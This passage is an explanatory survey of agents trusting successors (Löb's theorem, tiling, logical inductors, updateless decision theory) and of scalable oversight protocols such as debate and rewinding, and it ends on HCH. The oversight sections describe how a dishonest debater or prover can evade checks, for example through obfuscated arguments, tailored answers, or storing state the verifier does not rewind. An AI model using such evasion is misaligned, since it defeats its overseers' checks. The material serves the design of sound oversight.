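The countdown through PA₃, PA₂ and PA₁ stops, but some descending chains never do. According to Łełyk and Walsh, the logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that it can, even if all the theories are sound and contain PA. They also showed that if the theories are consistent, PA cannot prove the general statement that every theory in the list proves the next one consistent. A reasoner with only PA may still be able to confirm any given link.

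Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives a short construction, worked out with Paul Christiano at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Each theory Tₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

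If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and PA can check this for any particular n by calculation. So each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. It remains to show that the theories themselves are consistent:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then has no effect, and Tₙ proves just what PA does. Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA + Con(PA), Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on up to T₀.
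2. ZFC proves that all theories of this kind are consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
3. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction line by line. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids if ZFC is consistent.

T₀ is therefore consistent. So is T₁, because otherwise T₀ would prove both that T₁ is consistent and that it isn't, and the same argument applies to each later theory in the chain. Since the theories are consistent, their extra axioms are true, so every theory in the chain is sound. The chain is in effect a countdown from the position of the first contradiction in ZFC. If there is no contradiction, the countdown never ends, but no theory in the chain can prove that.

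A proof of consistency passes on only universal sentences, so these theories can support an endless line of agents only for certain goals. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", provided that a bounded calculation can check whether the world has survived to any given time. A goal such as "find a cure at some point" is an existence claim, so the proof does not pass it on. The loss of strength is milder than in the countdown from PA₃. Each theory proves at least one sentence that the next does not, but the ordinal that logicians also use to measure a theory's strength can fall only finitely often along the chain, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

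Stronger assurances are harder to pass on. A theory is 1-consistent if all its theorems of the form "for every x there is a y" are true. It is 2-consistent if the same holds for theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z". Łełyk and Walsh quote results by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh showing that a program can list an endless chain of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the next 1-consistent, but that no program can list such a chain for 2-consistency.

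The proof of the negative result uses the fact that a chain without its first link is still a chain. It also uses an equivalent definition of 2-consistency, that the theory contradicts no true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y".

1. Suppose that T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on form an endless chain for 2-consistency, which a program lists. T₁, T₂ and the rest then form one too.
2. Most of this second fact fits the form "for every x there is a y", because it states that for every link there is a proof about the next. The remaining part, that T₁ is 2-consistent, is something T₀ proves.
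3. T₀ contradicts no true sentence of that form. So T₀ remains consistent when we add the assumption "there is an endless chain for 2-consistency".
4. A weak theory of arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 from this assumption. The weak theory together with the assumption therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. The assumption is false.

Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov separately asked whether a chain for 2-consistency could exist if its list could be produced only by a program that can consult a perfect predictor of which programs halt. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how each theory picks out its successor. The table gives their results for 2-consistency, and they prove similar results for stronger assurances.

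| How each theory picks out the next | An endless chain exists | No endless chain exists |
|---|---|---|
| By a description of the next theory's axioms | For some descriptions where a program can list everything that is not an axiom | If a program can list the axioms |
| By a description of the program that lists the axioms, with an assurance about whichever program fits | For some descriptions of the form "for every x there is a y" | If the description has the form "there is an x such that for every y" |
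| By naming the program directly | Known only for weaker assurances, up to 1-consistency | If the chain has a description of the form "there is an x such that for every y", and each theory proves that some program fits it |

A reasoner can therefore trust a successor as strong as itself if each theory in the chain describes the next one's axioms, but not if it describes the next one's program. In the chains that do exist, a theory may trust "whatever fits this description" without being able to determine what fits it. A machine that writes its successor's code, however, has that successor's exact program. If each machine in a line computes the next, a program can list the whole line, so the negative result applies.

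When the assurances concern all sets of whole numbers, and not just the numbers themselves, even a complicated description can't produce an endless chain. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) proved in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis* that, above a standard base theory, no endless chain exists in which each theory is sound for sentences that begin "for every set of numbers" and proves the next one sound for them. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) proves a similar result over a stronger base theory, and that result also covers some theories whose axioms no program can list.

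### The procrastination paradox

If the theories only have to be consistent, not sound, each can prove that whatever the next one proves is true. The logician Albert Visser constructed an endless chain of such theories in 1988, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used another in their 2013 paper. The theories in both chains prove false sentences. The procrastination paradox shows what could go wrong for a machine that relied on such a chain.

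Suppose an endless line of agents, one for each day, has the goal that somebody eventually presses a button. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and presses it otherwise. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. Since it trusts any such proof, it concludes that someone will press the button after today, and it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has proved that someone will.

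A deadline removes the problem, because if the line ends on day 100, the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses the button. Agents that value early success more than late also have a reason not to wait. The agents in Fallenstein's chain avoid the false proof because they cannot trust each other's proofs of existence claims, such as "somebody will press the button."

The paradox does not rule out the endless chain for 1-consistency, in which each theory proves that the next one proves no false existence claims. The paradox also requires every agent to find its proof before its day is over. Since the theories in that chain prove no false existence claims, some agents must run out of time and press the button. Trust does no harm in this case only because those agents can't find their proofs in time.

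### Weaker licences to act

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried to keep the successors from getting weaker. Their method, parametric polymorphism, replaces the definite number of layers with κ, a symbol for an unspecified whole number. An agent with κ layers approves a successor with κ − 1, and because κ has no stated value, both agents can follow what is in effect the same rule. Weaver accepted that their constructions give an endless line of agents that never fall below a chosen level of deductive power, but found that the constructions had a "nonstandard flavor".

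Weaver's own proposal changes the condition for when an agent may act. It adds a symbol □ to the language, where □A means that A is assertible, meaning that a perfect rational justification for A exists. An axiom allows the step from A to □A, but none allows the step back, and the logic does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, a theory can prove that everything it proves is assertible. This does not lead to a contradiction through Löb's theorem, because the theory does not prove that everything it proves is true.

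A rule outside the theory, the "box rule", then lets □A ("A is assertible") permit any action that A would permit. Machine M can therefore act on its assistant's report without reading the proof, because it can infer □σ from "σ is provable". A simpler rule, that M may act whenever it knows σ to be provable, would also cover this case. But it would not cover a case where M can prove "for every number n, I can prove A(n)" but cannot prove that A(n) holds for every n. Weaver's axioms cover that case because they allow M to infer "it is assertible that A holds for every n" from "each A(n) is assertible".

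The box rule requires the designers, rather than the machine, to trust the original theory. Weaver proved that if the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. M cannot rely on this result because it cannot prove its own theory sound, so the designers have to be right about the theory before they install the rule. For example, if the original theory is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the extended theory proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. A machine with that theory could take "0 = 1" as permission to act.

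The box rule also does not cover a successor that acts for itself, since M would have to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver suggests that the successor could instead report its proofs to M, which would take the actions. If that is not possible, Weaver proposes an endless line of agents, with an unspecified number of □ symbols in front of the first agent's goal and one fewer for each new agent. Any finite set of the axioms holds for ordinary whole numbers, but all of them together do not, because the starting number of □ symbols would have to be larger than every whole number.

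According to *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), some agents that act on proofs can also approve successors like themselves if they can prove that their environment has certain favourable properties. A causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which others, is a suitable environment if it has the right structure. An agent in an unfamiliar world would first have to prove that the world has these properties.

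The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, proposed a larger change. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the reasoner is a heuristic estimator, a procedure that reads arguments about a mathematical quantity and gives its best guess. The arguments need not be proofs, and later ones can change the guess. Suppose the estimator reads an argument that there is another argument that X is large. If the estimator trusts itself, it should raise its guess for X without waiting to see the second argument. Löb's theorem and similar results do not seem to forbid this, perhaps because the estimator could lower its guess again later. Nobody has fully described such an estimator, so this remains a conjecture. Even if it is correct, the estimator's trust would not guarantee that its successor was right.

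### Trust by probability

People trust colleagues as capable as themselves without proving anything about them, so the obstacle may come from the demand for proof rather than from trust itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. He did not show that such agents would trust their successors.

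A logical inductor, a kind of algorithm introduced in 2016, gives a partial answer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it computes more. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a bet on a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. By definition, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited loss.

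A logical inductor eventually trusts its later selves. Roughly, if it supposes that it will give φ a probability above 90% on some later day, then on that supposition it gives φ at least about 90% today. It can do this without working out what the later probability will be. The later self runs the same algorithm but has had more time to compute, so it may have reached conclusions that today's self has not. This is trust in a stronger successor, which Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that needs proof.

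This trust is approximate, and the theorem guarantees it only in the long run, with no limit on the error on any particular day. The theorem also covers only what the inductor believes, while an agent has to decide what to do, including whether to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues study that decision. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A property tiles if an agent that has it trusts its own later stages in this sense, and so has no motive to remove it. Such an agent vouches that its later stages agree with it, not that they are correct, so harmful goals could tile too.

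Some common ways of deciding do not tile, even when the agent's goals stay the same. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100, minus half of $10). But after seeing heads, an agent that considers only the world it is now in refuses to pay. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it pays on heads.

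Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by having the agent choose the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew the outcome. In a later version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and so has the same value. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, so no stage of it has to trust another. A useful theorem has to allow for a successor whose actions the first agent cannot predict.

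The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, so one stage of the agent does have to rely on another. The stages may then fail to coordinate. Suppose the agent presses a green or a red button, forgets its choice and chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If one stage expects the other to press red, it will press red too, although pressing green both times would pay more. An earlier stage would want to force both choices to be green.

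The main theorem of Demski and colleagues is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each act of self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Forcing a later action is worth the same as only pretending to force it, in the case where the later self takes that action anyway.
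- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent expects a later self that picks the best action to do at least as well as if the agent had worked out that action itself.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the action its later self judges best is also part of the best combination of the two actions. This excludes cases like the coloured buttons.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that its later self follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which action that will produce.

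The agent gains nothing by forcing its later self to act in some way. Fairness implies that forcing an action is worth no more than the best combination of actions now and later. The third assumption implies that the agent expects a later self that aims for this combination to do at least as well, and the last two assumptions ensure that the later self does aim for it.

Unlike an agent that acts only on proof, this one does not have to prove that its later self's reasoning is sound. But much of its trust comes from the assumptions. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and single out one assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, as too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move. The agent need not predict the later action, but it must estimate that action's value as well as if it could. The proof also requires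 the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and others showed in 2013 how to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry out their method.

A more realistic theorem would have to cover agents that have not yet worked out the consequences of what they know. Demski and colleagues start from logical inductors but run into a conflict with UDT. A UDT agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the beginning, but a logical inductor has done hardly any computing by then, so its beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that combined the two might permanently commit itself to the judgements it made when it was least informed. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the early beliefs could prevent this, but they have not proved it.

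*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out full certification of a self-improving language model's successor. It instead accepts approximate trust over a bounded period. A fixed end date avoids the problem of endless chains, but trust beyond that date needs a new justification.

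## What can a weak verifier learn from a stronger party it does not trust?

The agents in the last section had to decide whether to trust a successor before it acted. A weak party can sometimes avoid that decision by checking each of the stronger party's answers as it arrives. Complexity theorists have worked out which questions a weak machine can settle this way in a reasonable time.

### Helpers that add nothing

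Suppose a program takes n² steps on an input of length n and can query a second program, which takes m² steps on a query of length m. In n² steps, the first program can make at most n² queries, each of length at most n². Answering them all therefore takes at most n² × (n²)² = n⁶ steps. That is still polynomial time, so the first program could solve the same problems alone by running the second as a subroutine.

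P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. An oracle is a helper that always answers questions of some kind correctly, in a single step. P with an oracle for P is still P, because the program could work out the oracle's answers itself in polynomial time. Adding more links changes nothing if their number is fixed in advance. However, in HCH, an idealised tree in which a human consults copies of the same human, the number of helpers in a row can grow with the question.

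The helper can still reduce the first program's work. If the helper runs on another machine, the first program takes n² steps instead of up to n⁶. When n = 100, that is ten thousand steps instead of up to a trillion.

Two other classes, BPP and PSPACE, gain nothing from helpers of their own kind. BPP contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve by tossing coins, with the right answer at least two thirds of the time. Errors could accumulate over many questions, but the caller can repeat each question and take the majority answer. If it asks 1,000 questions and repeats each until the chance of error is below 1 in 100,000, the chance that all the answers are right is above 99%. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such a program can answer its own questions one at a time, reusing the same memory for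 each.

### When a "no" has no short proof

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time program can check. An oracle for NP probably does make an NP machine stronger. For example, an engineer might ask whether some circuit with at most 100 gates does the same job as an existing circuit with 1,000. Somebody can propose a smaller circuit, but the engineer still has to check that no input makes the two behave differently. An NP oracle can say whether such an input exists. Anyone given one can run both circuits on it and see the difference. But if the oracle says "no", the engineer has to trust it, because nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that two circuits always agree.

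The extra power therefore comes from the oracle's unproved "no" answers. If every "no" also had a short proof, an NP machine could guess and check that proof itself and would not need the oracle. The problems that an NP machine can solve with an NP oracle form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An NP machine with an oracle for the second level can solve the problems in the third, and so on.

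Nobody has proved that the second level is larger than NP. A proof would also show that P and NP differ, because if they were equal the oracle would add nothing. AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in 2026, but not this one. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's October release of solutions to 372 major open problems. Fortnow found that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to being solved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on the same blog on 3 December, he still expected no proof within a lifetime "by man or machine".

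The closest result so far is VP ≠ VNP, a theorem that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November. It shows that no polynomial-size circuit that can only add and multiply can compute the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a square table of numbers. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the theorem separates none of the traditional classes, because ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than these.

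The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying a logical formula with n variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI disproved this in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows roughly as n log log n/√(log n). This is slower than any constant multiple of n, but the running time is still far more than polynomial. Finding a solution without help is therefore somewhat easier than most theorists thought, but still appears much harder than checking one.

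OpenAI also proved that coin tosses add no computing power to machines whose memory grows only as the logarithm of the input (L = RL = BPL). *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) sets out an older proof that coin tosses alone never take polynomial-time machines beyond the second level of the hierarchy.

Most theorists still think that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, then raised it by a point after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

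### Questioning a prover that may lie

In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one except with a small probability. The verifier relies on its own calculations and coin tosses.

The coin tosses are essential. Without them, the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. The verifier would then only be checking a written proof, which would limit it to problems in NP.

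The sum-check protocol shows how the verifier uses its coin flips. Suppose the verifier wants the sum of g(x, y) = x + 2xy + y over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. All calculations are modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 6. It also sends the expression 4x + 1, which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1).
2. The verifier puts x = 0 and x = 1 into this expression and gets 1 + 5 = 6, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and calculates 4 × 10 + 1 = 41.
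3. The prover sends 21y + 10, which should equal g(10, y).
4. The verifier puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 10 + 31 = 41, as it should. It picks another random number, say 7, and calculates 21 × 7 + 10 = 157, which leaves 56.
5. The verifier calculates g(10, 7) for itself. It gets 10 + 140 + 7 = 157, which also leaves 56, and accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 7. Sending the correct expression, 4x + 1, would reveal that the claim is false, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 5x + 1. At x = 10 this gives 51 instead of 41, and the prover now has to justify 51. It could send 31y + 10, which passes the next test because 10 + 41 = 51. But at y = 7 this gives 227, which leaves a remainder of 25, while g(10, 7) leaves a remainder of 56, so the verifier rejects the claim.

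The verifier accepts only expressions of the form "a number times x, plus a number" (and likewise for y). Two different expressions of this form agree at no more than one of the 101 possible challenges. The lie therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of going undetected in each round, or about 2% over both rounds. Replacing 101 with a larger prime can make this chance as small as the verifier wants.

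With two variables, the verifier could have added up the four cases itself. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ cases, but the verifier needs only 100 short exchanges and one calculation of g.

The protocol also deals with the "no" answers that the engineer had to take on trust. Any logical formula can become a polynomial if "A and B" turns into A × B and "not A" into 1 − A. The sum over all cases then counts the ways to satisfy the formula, and a prover can show that there are none by proving that the sum is 0. (The prime has to be larger than the number of cases, so that a large count cannot leave a remainder of 0.)

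Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced this method around 1990. Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem in PSPACE, which includes working out who wins many board games with a limited number of moves. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, because a machine with polynomial memory can try every possible conversation and find the prover's best replies. IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, is therefore exactly PSPACE.

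The verifier reaches conclusions it could not reach alone in polynomial time, unless BPP equals PSPACE, which almost nobody believes. It would reach them alone with unlimited time, so in the logician's sense the chain still adds nothing beyond its first link.

### How many questions does it take?

In the 1980s, László Babai and Shlomo Moran studied conversations in which the verifier's messages are simply its coin tosses, which the prover can see. They proved that with any fixed number of rounds, the verifier can solve only the problems it could solve with one challenge and one reply.

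The proof works by swapping the order of messages. Suppose the prover sends a 20-bit message and the verifier then tosses coins to test it, so that any given false message passes a third of the time. If the verifier tosses its coins first, a dishonest prover can search about a million messages for a false one that passes. To make this search unlikely to succeed, the verifier announces the coins for 14 separate tests, and the message has to pass them all. Any given false message now passes about once in 4.8 million tries, so the chance that any of the million messages passes is at most 22%.

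After a swap, two consecutive messages come from the same party and can merge into one, shortening the conversation. Each swap also lengthens the messages by a polynomial factor, so the method works only for a fixed number of rounds. It can't shorten sum-check to two messages, because sum-check has a round for every variable. If two messages were enough for all of PSPACE, PSPACE would lie in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which few theorists believe. Secret coins don't help much either, since Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that a verifier can make its coins public by adding about two messages.

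### Human judgement as a black box

An AI company might want to check that a model has written a long contract correctly, where "correctly" depends on what a human expert would accept. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat the expert as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The aim is to verify the contract while asking the expert about only a few passages. The same framework also covers a large database such as the web, which a verifier can consult but not read in full.

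Sum-check fails in this setting because its last step requires a value of g at inputs other than 0 and 1. The verifier could calculate g(10, 7) from a formula, but an expert who can say only whether a clause is acceptable cannot give that value.

A result relativizes if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to matter for AI safety. Otherwise it covers only questions that someone has already turned into explicit mathematics.

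With some oracles, a single prover can convince a verifier of much less. Normally it can convince the verifier of anything a quantum computer can work out in polynomial time. But Computational Complexity describes a 2026 result by Adam Bouland and colleagues showing that, with a certain oracle, this is no longer true.

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no interactive proof can handle every computation that consults an oracle if the verifier asks the oracle only a few questions. For example, a contract might be valid only if an expert would accept all of its 1,000 clauses. If a prover lies about one clause, the verifier may have to ask the expert about nearly all of them to find the lie.

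### Adding an opponent

A second AI system can expose the lie by pointing to the bad clause, so the verifier has to ask the expert only one question. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two strong debaters argue for opposite answers, and a weak judge decides who has won.

In the engineer's problem, one debater, Alice, proposes a smaller circuit. The other, Bob, names an input on which he claims the two circuits differ, and the judge runs both circuits on it. Bob wins if the outputs differ, and otherwise Alice wins. The judge no longer has to trust an oracle's "no" and relies instead on Bob's failure to find a counterexample, which is good evidence only if Bob can find counterexamples and wants to.

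Each additional step lets a debate reach one more level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, and this result does relativize. The judge only has to check the point where the argument ends, and can ask a human to judge it. Nobody has found a way to shorten debates as Babai and Moran shortened conversations with a single prover, because their method relies on one side's messages being random, and both debaters choose their messages to win.

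These results assume that the debater with the true answer finds and plays a winning strategy. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because both AI systems need the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them has to be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already noted that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

### Flaws that neither side can find

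In the original theory, the debaters also had unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can win when computing power is limited, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, let N be the product of two different 300-digit primes. A fast test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that N is prime because no number from 2 up to √N divides it. She splits this into one claim about the lower half of the range and another about the upper half. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of the claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly where the smaller factor is. If he challenges the true claim, he loses. To reach the factor, he would have to pick the correct half about 1,000 times in a row. Under these rules, Bob can only challenge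 Alice's argument and cannot offer the test as his own.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Irving published with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras in 2024, removes the repeated splitting. Debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge, and an honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. However, the method works for fewer problems. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues compare the method to making a programmer document every piece of a program so thoroughly that the documentation already contains an answer to any plausible criticism.

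Their own protocol, which first appeared in 2025, still has Alice divide her claim into parts, but Bob now gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then has to choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example of the primes, Bob can give each half a 50% chance of containing no factor. If Alice can't factor N either, she can't tell which of his figures is too high. Bob wins if neither of them can locate the flaw.

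This makes it harder to defend some true claims. An argument that needs all of 1,000 parts to be true may fail if Bob gives each part a 99.9% chance, because he would still expect one false part. Alice could then be right about every part but unable to show that any of Bob's estimates is far off. The protocol therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument to win. With computing power not much greater than Alice's, an honest Bob can defeat false claims on average whether or not the argument is stable.

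An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability by the probability of each part given the others. The July 2026 revision instead uses the probability of each part taken separately.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either choose a part of Alice's argument to dispute or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. If that objection is right, Alice loses.

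Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most papers in a field support it, and says that two thirds do. If most papers don't support it, the true share is at most half, so she lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from her two thirds, he will find a lie at least a quarter of the time (1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4). If she claims instead that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

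Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. If the parts of Alice's argument have parts of their own, down to a depth of d, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each run of the debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs are enough to catch a lie 99% of the time. If each claim has 99 parts, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level.

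Honest play is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Bob can win on average over many questions, using a strategy that depends on Alice's. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each step, finding a false part takes on the order of ρ^d questions. To extend debate to more sensitive arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how human judgements are structured.

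### Doing without the truthful debater

A similar restriction can make the second debater unnecessary. Chen and colleagues study ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A contract that fails if one clause in 1,000 is unacceptable is not robust in this sense. They argue that robustness is natural for human judgement, since a result that depends on a few fallible answers isn't worth much. Designers could make a task more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

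The prover lists the answers it claims the oracle would give. If the computation is robust, a wrong output means that more than a fraction ε of those answers are wrong, so the verifier can find an error by asking the oracle a few of the same questions, chosen at random.

The method is harder to apply when later questions depend on earlier answers. The verifier then also has to check that the prover has asked the right questions, and a dishonest prover could adjust its earlier answers to suit whichever ones the verifier inspects. To prevent this, the prover must first send checksums, short summaries that commit it to one set of answers. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles that behave like simple polynomials. The verifier then needs to ask the oracle only one question, but the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

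*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the approach more efficient by relying on the fact that the verifier often runs the prover on its own computer. The verifier can save the state of an AI model, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first question, because it has no record of that question. Restoring the model has much the same effect as questioning a second prover that cannot communicate with the first. As in the earlier protocols for robust computations, no prover has to be truthful.

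In the new protocol, the model computes its full list of claimed answers and a record of the computation, but does not send them. The verifier requests a few entries, restoring the model before each request, and asks the oracle the corresponding questions. If ε is 0.31, each random question misses the errors with probability at most 0.69. The chance that 77 such questions all miss is below 1 in 2 trillion, however long the list is.

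Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image and is correct 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The table gives medians over up to 50 images, with running times as multiples of the time needed to do the computation directly.

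| Oracle questions in the full computation | Questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| About 4 million | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| About 67 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of questions is the most relevant figure for human oversight, because a human judgement takes far longer than a computer's lookup. That number hardly changes while the computation grows by a factor of more than 260,000.

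However, as Guan and colleagues note, the verifier could have estimated the majority vote without the prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels itself. The protocol should become useful when a computation processes the oracle's answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, but their test did neither. They also selected images with clear majorities, so the results don't show how often real tasks are robust.

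The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier does not rewind. A model under test therefore can't have free access to the web or a shared file system. Restoring a large model before every question also takes time, and the experiment did not count that time.

Unlike the proof systems that blockchains use, some of which can also certify earlier proofs, the new protocol needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI has begun to undermine assumptions that cryptographers relied on. They cite the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that builds on that refutation.

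### When the verifier makes mistakes

All these protocols assume that the verifier carries out its checks correctly. Those with an oracle also treat the human's answers as the definition of what is right. But a person reviewing a model's argument may misread a line or get tired. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a human verifier who errs at a limited rate.

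Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, and the reviewer never misses an exposed fault but wrongly sees one in 1% of checks. After 29 checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 5%, but the reviewer has also rejected about a quarter of the true ones.

Smaller checks can help if they take sufficiently less effort. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person verifying the product of two large tables of numbers. Under their assumptions about the mental effort each task takes, five small random checks keep the risks of accepting a wrong product and rejecting a correct one within the chosen limits, while multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort does not. But their guarantee requires a known minimum chance that each check exposes a false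 claim, however the model answers. Choosing at random from a fixed list of requirements can provide that minimum. Only asking the model to explain itself does not, so its explanation doesn't count as evidence.

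## Does a tree of helpers exceed the person at the top?

A person can also gain from helpers no more able than themselves, if there are enough helpers and each does a small part of the work. Christiano described an extreme case in 2016, in which a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

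HCH relies on agreement between the links, so the copies share Hugh's mistakes as well as his judgement. The important question here is whether the tree can reach conclusions that Hugh could not reach alone in the time he has.

### One question, many helpers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person at the top asks three helpers which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The helper with the first question asks three more helpers about the needs of particular passengers, the likely number of passengers and general performance. The helper who assesses performance asks about delays, about speeds and waiting times, and about the cost of getting people from the station to their door. The helpers then pass their answers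 back up, and combining them takes value judgements, such as how much money a shorter wait is worth.

If everyone asks b questions and the tree has d levels below the top, the number of helpers is

b + b² + … + b^d.

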